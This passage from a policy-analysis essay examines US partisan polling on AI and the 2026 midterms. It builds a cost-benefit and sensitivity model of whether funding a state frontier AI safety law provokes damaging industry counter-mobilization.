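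If the partisan gap on AI grew as the climate gap did, starting from equal concern in 2025, it would reach 35 points around 2035. That would be too late to do much harm to a rule that will be obsolete in a decade. But Pew's gap on AI moved 20 points in three years, nearly twice as fast as the climate gap. At that rate, it would reach 35 points in about 2030. Neither projection deserves much confidence, because half a dozen data points are too few to show whether a trend will continue. Still, the faster one suggests that advocates shouldn't count on having ten years before the gap gets that wide.

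Climate policy is also an imperfect comparison because it raised energy prices in places that depended on oil and coal, which gave many Republican voters a personal reason to resist. A frontier safety law costs the typical Republican voter nothing. Republicans who oppose such laws would be following their leaders or a general dislike of regulation, and either could change more easily than a local economy.

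### Politicians are less united than voters

The Senate's near-unanimous vote to drop the moratorium on state AI laws is the strongest evidence that Republican politicians would accept AI rules. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, according to Eichen and colleagues. But nearly all House Republicans had voted for the moratorium less than two months earlier, because it was part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterward that she hadn't known the bill included it. Neither vote is a reliable measure of how many Republicans support safety rules, since senators were also defending states' right to make their own laws.

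By November 2025 Republicans were openly divided over a second attempt. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who argued that Trump was getting his AI policy from an adviser whose interests conflicted with those of his voters. Toscano wanted Trump to listen to religious groups, workers and the child-safety movement. Democratic Senator Chris Murphy drew a partisan lesson from the same fight, saying "the AI industry controls this White House."

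Some Republicans continued to sponsor AI safety bills. Doug Fiefia's transparency bill in Utah passed a House committee with no votes against it, which is good evidence that Republican legislators were not firmly opposed to such a law. It failed after the White House objected. According to NDTV Profit, Representative Celeste Maloy, also of Utah, introduced a bill in Congress to evaluate AI systems for nuclear risks, and Public First supported her in the midterms.

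A president's opposition can do more than a super PAC's to make an issue partisan, because it shows voters and legislators where the party stands. Trump has repeatedly signaled his opposition but hasn't yet persuaded the country. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he handled AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

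Neither party has persuaded voters that AI is its issue. Only about half of each party's supporters in the AP-NORC poll said their own party would handle AI better. In an earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 24 percent of people thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the largest such share for any policy in the survey. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that views on AI didn't closely follow party. Within weeks of that poll, AP-NORC found a gap of about 25 points between the parties on the speed of AI development, so how partisan the answers are evidently still depends on the question.

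### Did the midterms widen the gap?

The 2026 campaigns gave voters clearer cues than before. Dozens of Democrats won after running against the technology industry, according to NDTV Profit. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, made data centers central to their campaigns. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

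Voters in both parties remained wary of AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, a share too large to come from one party alone. The CBS exit poll found that most Republicans opposed building a data center in their community, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Most opponents of data centers voted Democratic, but this is weaker evidence than it looks for CBS's conclusion that the opposition benefited Democrats. Democrats won the election and large majorities of voters opposed local data centers, so Democratic voters and data center opponents would overlap heavily even if nobody had voted on the issue. Only about a quarter of voters in the AP Voter Poll called AI a "crucial" factor, while about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major one, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the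 midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).

The election probably made AI more partisan among politicians than among voters. Congress will have more Democrats who campaigned against the industry, and a Republican president still opposes stricter rules. If voters follow those leaders, polls in 2027 and 2028 will show a wider partisan gap on specific duties too. Republican voters have opposed data centers despite Trump's enthusiasm for building AI, which suggests they may not follow. But a data center is a visible local nuisance, so people need less guidance from politicians to judge it than to judge a safety framework.

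### How much of the gap belongs in the backlash term?

A partisan gap counts against a safety campaign only to the extent that the campaign caused it. Trump's alliance with technology executives, electricity prices and Democrats' frequent attacks on billionaires would have divided the parties over AI even without a bill on catastrophic risk. Public First and Leading the Future both support candidates in both parties, so neither network has an obvious interest in a partisan split.

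Advocates' choice of message could still contribute to making AI regulation partisan. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them and extinction had the least. They want campaigns to make AI a higher priority for voters, because politicians and lobbyists decide the issues that voters rank low. Several of them work for groups that campaign on AI, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the influence of politicians and lobbyists on low-ranking issues is well established.

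Jobs may be a riskier campaign theme than child safety. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, according to Pew. By 2026, the figures were 68 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats. A campaign about jobs would reach more worried people than before, but Democrats are starting to treat the issue as theirs. Child safety has prominent Republican supporters, so it looks less likely to divide the parties.

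Even a small contribution to a lasting partisan split could do substantial harm, because the split would affect every later rule. In the example at the start of this section, a rise in the hazard rate from 2 to 4.6 percent cuts a law's expected years in force by about 12 percent. If the same rise applied to future wins worth $500 million, about $60 million of that value would be lost. If the safety movement caused a tenth of the rise, it would be responsible for about $6 million of the loss, and one grant for a small fraction of that. Extra laws in Democratic states could make up for some or all of the loss, unless a Republican Congress overrode them all at once.

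## How much does the conclusion change with the assumptions?

With middle values for every assumption, a $1 million grant toward the hypothetical AI law has a net benefit of $5.8 million. The grant becomes a net loss if safety advocacy caused more than about 36 percent of the industry's opposition, or if that opposition lowers the value of later rules by more than about 22 percent. The result hardly changes with the added risk that opponents reverse the law itself, the part of the backlash term that analysts most often include.

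### Putting numbers into the formula

The law is still worth $10 million a year for ten years, and the grant still raises its chance of passing by ten percentage points. Its baseline hazard rate is 5 percent a year, made up of 2 percent for repeal by its own legislature and 3 percent for preemption, which means a 6 percent chance of preemption in each two-year Congress. The net benefit is the gain from the law, minus the harm to later rules, plus the value of other states copying the law, minus costs:

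- Gain = 0.1 × $10 million × expected years in force. The hazard rate is 5% + (trigger chance × induced share × added hazard).
- Harm = trigger chance × induced share × damage to later rules × value of future wins.
- Copying = 0.1 × 10% × value of future wins.
- Costs = $2 million, for the grant and a tenth of a $10 million fight to defend the law.

The trigger chance is how likely organized opponents are to fight. The induced share is the fraction of their effort that would not exist without the safety campaign. If the trigger chance already counts only how much the campaign raises the likelihood of a fight, the analyst should leave out the induced share, because including it would discount the harm twice.

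| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Ground | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced share | 0% | 17% | 61% | $0, $9 million or $33 million of Leading the Future's $54 million | Spending data and a judged baseline |
| Hazard added by all opposition, per year | 0.6 points | 2 points | 6 points | Lobbying studies, scaled up to $54 million | Data from other industries, stretched by judgment |
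| Trigger chance | 20% | 60% | 100% | At least three of five frontier bills met a visible campaign | A very small count |
| Damage to later rules if opponents fight | −10% (a gain) | 10% | 30% | Fear of attack against new allies and publicity | Judgment |
| Value of future wins | $50 million | $500 million | $1 billion | Half a law, five laws or ten | Judgment |

The low value for damage is negative because a fight can help advocates. After the White House opposed his bill, Doug Fiefia beat a sitting Utah state senator by 69.5 to 30.5 percent in the Republican primary, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues report that a new AI safety caucus in the US House had more than two dozen members within a month of the midterms, and that Democrats took full control of six more states. Every state that has passed a frontier law so far had a Democratic governor and legislature at the time,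 so half a law looks like a pessimistic value for future wins.

In the middle case, the hazard rate is 5% + (0.6 × 1/6 × 2 points), or 5.2%. The law is then expected to stay in force for 7.8 years, so the gain is $7.8 million. The harm is 0.6 × 1/6 × 10% × $500 million, or $5 million. Copying adds $5 million, which cancels the harm, and subtracting the $2 million in costs leaves a net benefit of $5.8 million. Without copying, the net benefit would be $0.8 million.

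This calculation is unfavorable to the grant because it attributes the full 17 percent, an estimate for the whole safety movement, to a single campaign.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows the net benefit when one assumption takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values. The differences are based on unrounded figures.

| Assumption | Net benefit at low value | Net benefit at high value | Difference |
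|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to later rules | $15.8 million | −$4.2 million | $20.0 million |
| Induced share | $10.9 million | −$7.7 million | $18.6 million |
| Trigger chance | $9.2 million | $2.4 million | $6.8 million |
| Added hazard | $5.8 million | $5.7 million | $0.2 million |
| Value of future wins | $5.8 million | $5.8 million | $0 |

The added hazard matters so little because it affects one law, and the grant gets credit for only a tenth of that law.

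The zero for the value of future wins is misleading because it depends on the harm and the benefit from copying canceling out, as they do in the middle case, where each equals 1 percent of that value. If the damage to later rules is 30 percent instead of 10, raising the value of future wins from $50 million to $1 billion lowers the net benefit from $4.8 million to −$14.2 million.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, argue that moving one input at a time is inadequate unless the model is linear. They picture the inputs as the dimensions of a cube with the middle case at its center. Moving one input can reach the center of a face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points therefore fit inside a sphere that touches the faces. That sphere fills about 16 percent of the cube with five inputs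 and only a quarter of one percent with ten.

Three values for each of five assumptions make 243 combinations, and the one-at-a-time table covers 11 of them, counting the middle case. The net benefit is negative in 48 of the 243. It is negative in only 3 of 81 combinations when future wins are worth $50 million, but in 21 of 81 at $500 million and 24 of 81 at $1 billion. The value of future wins is therefore one of the most important assumptions, even though it has no effect in the table. Changing the added hazard never changes the sign of the net benefit.

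The results range from a loss of $169 million to a gain of $77 million. Saltelli and colleagues warn that when a range is awkwardly wide, modelers are tempted to narrow their inputs until the output looks respectable. Here the temptation would be to cut the 30 percent damage figure because no data support it, though no data rule it out either.

### Three accounts of the opposition

The scenarios below change several assumptions together. Future wins are worth $500 million in each.

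| | Coming anyway | Mostly induced but weak | Mostly induced and damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced share | 0% | 61% | 61% |
| Trigger chance | Not needed | 60% | 60% |
| Damage to later rules | Not needed | 2% | 10% |
| Hazard rate the law faces | 7% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Gain from the law | $7.2 million | $7.8 million | $7.1 million |
| Harm to later rules | $0 | −$3.7 million | −$18.3 million |
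| Copying | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Costs | −$2 million | −$2 million | −$2 million |
| Net benefit | $10.2 million | $7.1 million | −$8.2 million |

If the industry would have organized whatever advocates did, the full 2 points of added hazard belong in the baseline, which rises to 7 percent. The grant's only effect on later rules was then to give other states a text to copy. Leading the Future imitated the crypto industry's super PAC, which supports the view that the industry would have organized anyway.

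In the weak scenario, safety advocacy caused most of the opposition, and the opposition achieved little. The harm is 0.6 × 0.61 × 2% × $500 million, or $3.7 million. One reason to believe this account is that the two AI networks pulled back after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge's analysis of the filings, reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

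The damaging scenario keeps the high induced share and uses the middle value for damage, 10 percent, which is enough to make the grant harmful on net. With 30 percent damage, the harm would be $55 million and the net benefit about −$45 million.

These losses assume that the campaign caused all of the induced opposition. If it caused only a tenth, its induced share in the damaging scenario falls to about 6 percent, the harm falls to $1.8 million and the net benefit rises to $9.0 million. A donor who believes the movement has provoked a damaging fight could therefore still be right to fund one more bill.

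### Where the sign changes

The break-even values below keep the other assumptions in the middle:

- The induced share is 36 percent, or about $19 million of Leading the Future's $54 million.
- The damage to later rules is 22 percent.
- The grant raises the chance of passage by five percentage points instead of ten.
- The donor's money would do $3.90 of good per dollar elsewhere. The formula assumes only one dollar.

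The grant keeps a net benefit of $2.4 million even if a fight is certain, so the trigger chance has no break-even value. For the grant to only break even, the added hazard would have to be implausibly high, at more than 400 percentage points a year.

The last figure in the list may be enough to settle the decision for a donor with good alternatives. A donor who can get $5 of benefit per dollar from another grant should reject this one in the middle case, even if they aren't especially worried about counter-mobilization.

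Whether the grant's net benefit is positive or negative usually depends on pairs of assumptions. The next table gives the value of future wins at which the net benefit falls to zero. If future wins are worth more than that, the grant does net harm.

| Induced share | 10% damage | 20% damage | 30% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Never | $580 million | $290 million |
| 33% | $570 million | $190 million | $115 million |
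| 61% | $210 million | $89 million | $56 million |

If future wins are worth $500 million, a quick check is to multiply the induced share of the opposition by the percentage damage to those wins. The grant's net value turns negative when the product exceeds about 3.6 percent. An induced share of one third and damage of 10 percent give 3.3 percent, so the net value is still slightly positive. Two people whose estimates of the induced share differ by a factor of two can still agree about the grant if they both think the damage is small enough.

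### Assumptions that move together

In all of these tables, each assumption varies independently of the others. In health economics, *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) recommends using a joint probability distribution for dependent inputs, which gives the probability of each combination. Without one, much of the calculation covers cases that can't happen, such as a very strict law that nobody opposes.

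Suppose advocates write a tougher bill, worth $20 million a year instead of $10 million. If nothing else changes, the net benefit rises from $5.8 million to $13.6 million. But a tougher bill is harder to pass and threatens companies more. Suppose the grant now raises its chance of passing by seven points, the trigger chance is 90 percent, the induced share is a third and the baseline hazard is 8 percent:

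- The hazard rate is 8% + (0.9 × 1/3 × 2 points) = 8.6%, so the law has 6.7 expected years in force.
- The gain is 0.07 × $20 million × 6.7 = $9.4 million.
- The harm is 0.9 × 1/3 × 10% × $500 million = $15 million.
- Copying adds 0.07 × 10% × $500 million = $3.5 million.
- Costs are $1.7 million.

The tougher bill would be worth twice as much if it became law, but paying for it does harm, with a net benefit of −$3.8 million. These four adjustments are invented, and a bill can be tougher in ways that cost companies little.

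Changing the time horizon also changes several assumptions at once. Keith quotes Fiefia objecting to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." If transformative AI makes today's rules obsolete in three years, their eventual repeal loses little value. Later rules lose a larger share of their value than the present one does. If they arrive at a steady pace, there is time for only three-tenths as many, and each has three-tenths as long to work, so the value of future wins falls to 9 percent of what it was, or $45 million.

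In the damaging scenario, a three-year horizon lowers the gain to $2.7 million and the harm to $1.7 million. The net benefit is −$0.5 million instead of −$8.2 million. Shortening the law's life but leaving future wins at $500 million gives −$12.6 million, which is further from −$0.5 million than ignoring the horizon does. People who expect transformative AI soon therefore have less reason to worry about spillover than people who don't. But they have more reason to worry that the grant's benefits will be brief, unless a year of safety rules is worth much more just before such systems arrive.

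### What would better information be worth?

Research is worth paying for when its result might change what the donor does. To estimate how much it is worth, the analyst needs probabilities as well as ranges. Suppose the assumptions are independent, and each has a 25 percent chance of taking its low value, a 50 percent chance of its middle value and a 25 percent chance of its high value. The average net benefit is then $3.6 million. This is lower than in the middle case because the high value for the induced share is much further from the middle value than the low one is. The chance of a loss is 21 percent.

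*How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, a 2023 statement by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a similar practice. GiveWell's researchers give a best guess for each important input, with a range that has a 50% chance of containing the true value. For one malaria-net campaign in Uganda, the best guess is 18 times the value of cash transfers and the range is 7 to 27. When there are no data, for example on how much advocacy speeds up a policy, they start with an estimate that seems reasonable and adjust it after talking to experts and looking at other countries.

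GiveWell still bases its decisions on its best guess. Noah Haber, who won its contest for criticism, wanted it to use a lower bound such as the 20th percentile, because picking the highest of many noisy estimates favors those that err upward. The invented grant's average is $3.6 million, but its 20th percentile is about −$0.9 million, so GiveWell's rule would accept the grant and Haber's would reject it.

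GiveWell objects to using a lower bound because its inputs already include skeptical adjustments, so a lower bound would push the estimate below what its staff believe. That argument is weaker for AI policy, where there is little evidence on which to base such adjustments. Losses from counter-mobilization may also not average out over many grants, since one angry industry can damage all of them. Using the average still seems better, because a donor who acted on the 20th percentile would pass up most political work, including defending laws already won.

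The value of knowing one assumption perfectly is how much better the donor would do, on average, by deciding with that knowledge than without it. If the donor learned that the induced share was 61 percent, the expected net benefit would be −$8.1 million and the donor would keep the money. Lower shares wouldn't change the decision. There is a 25 percent chance of learning that the share is 61 percent, so the knowledge is worth $2.0 million.

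Rothery and colleagues treat this figure as a ceiling, because a study that costs more can't be worth doing and one that costs less still might not be. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao, who calculated the value of research for GiveWell's charities, suggest spending about a tenth of the ceiling, since no real study removes all doubt. Applied to the invented grant, that gives these research prices:

| Assumption | Value of knowing it perfectly | Research price | What the money could pay for |
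|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to later rules | $2.7 million | $270,000 | Sponsorship of frontier bills against other AI bills in the same states, with confidential interviews of legislators who dropped one |
| Induced share | $2.0 million | $200,000 | State lobbying records from California, New York and Illinois, matched by date to each stage of the bills |
| Trigger chance | $0.3 million | $33,000 | A list of every frontier bill since 2023, including those that died quietly, and who fought each one |
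| Added hazard | $0 | Nothing | – |
| Value of future wins | $0 alone | Nothing alone | – |

Under these probabilities, knowing any one of the top three assumptions for certain would reverse the donor's choice a quarter of the time. Damage to later rules ranks first because knowing it would let the donor avoid the largest losses. Learning the value of future wins as well would be worth about $0.3 million more, so an analyst might study both together. Each price is for one grant, so a donor who expects to make ten similar grants could pay ten times as much for the same information.

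Learning the added hazard is worth nothing, even though it has the best historical data. Nolan and colleagues found something similar. Perfect information about GiveWell's top charities was worth up to 11.3 percent of its budget, and nearly all of that value came from one charity with a very uncertain estimate, not from the highest-ranked charity. In the check of Neyman's election model, too, the input most worth researching was the cost of a vote, not the allowance for opposition. But these rankings depend on the ranges assumed for the inputs. For anyone who thinks the induced share can't exceed 30 percent, studying it is worth nothing, because no value in that range would stop the grant.

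### Deciding in advance what would count as evidence

Both sides can fit almost any event into their account of who started the fight, but writing down the adjustments in advance makes that harder. The changes below start from the averages under the same probabilities, including an induced share of 24 percent and a net benefit of $3.6 million.

| Evidence | What changes | New average net benefit |
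|---|---|---|
| After a frontier law passes, OpenAI's lobbying growth rises by 50 points or more while Google's and Microsoft's doesn't | Induced share, from 24% to 35% | $0.2 million |
| OpenAI's lobbying growth stays within 10 points of its earlier rate | Induced share, from 24% to 14% | $6.5 million |
| Frontier bills lose a third of their sponsors compared with other AI bills in the same states | Damage to later rules, from 10% to 17% | −$1.2 million |
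| Frontier bills keep pace with other AI bills | Damage to later rules, from 10% to 3% | $8.4 million |
| Two large polls in a row find a partisan gap of 15 points or more on a specific duty, such as audits | Baseline hazard, from 5% to 7.6%, in states where control could change | $2.8 million |
| One chamber of Congress passes preemption with little in place of the state laws | Chance of preemption in that Congress, from 6% to 20% | $2.6 million |

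For lobbying and sponsorship, the sizes of the changes assume that, compared with the middle value, the high value makes the worrying result twice as likely and the low value makes it half as likely. The reverse holds for the reassuring result. Under these assumptions, one surge in lobbying would bring the grant close to break-even, and a fall in sponsorship would take it below break-even.

The lobbying rule uses a change in growth because OpenAI's spending was already rising fast as it caught up with larger companies. Super PAC money needs a test based on its targets, because Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News, and new spending alone would be weak evidence that policy wins induced it. The induced share should rise to 35 percent, as it would after a lobbying surge, if the money is spent against sponsors of new safety laws, and fall to 14 percent if most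 of it goes to safe seats again.

A wider partisan gap in general worry about AI should add at most half a point to the hazard if there is no gap on specific duties. The polls also need about 1,500 respondents from each party.

The estimate for preemption needs the most care because so many announcements look like progress toward it. Broadband Breakfast points out that none of the main attempts in the year to November 2026 was a statute. More executive orders, frameworks and agency statements should not change the 6 percent chance of preemption. A final court ruling that accepted the FTC's theory should count as much as a vote by one chamber. A lopsided vote to remove preemption from a larger bill, like the Senate's in 2025, should lower the chance only to 4 percent, since senators had other reasons for that vote. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so 6 percent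 may already be too high.

If Congress passes Trahan's version, a federal floor that overrides only weaker state laws, the hazard rate for stricter laws shouldn't rise, but the copying term should fall to zero because states would no longer need to copy duties that already applied everywhere. That change alone brings the average net benefit to −$1.5 million. A state law that repeated the federal duties would also add almost nothing while it was in force, so the donor would do better to fund a rule that went beyond them.
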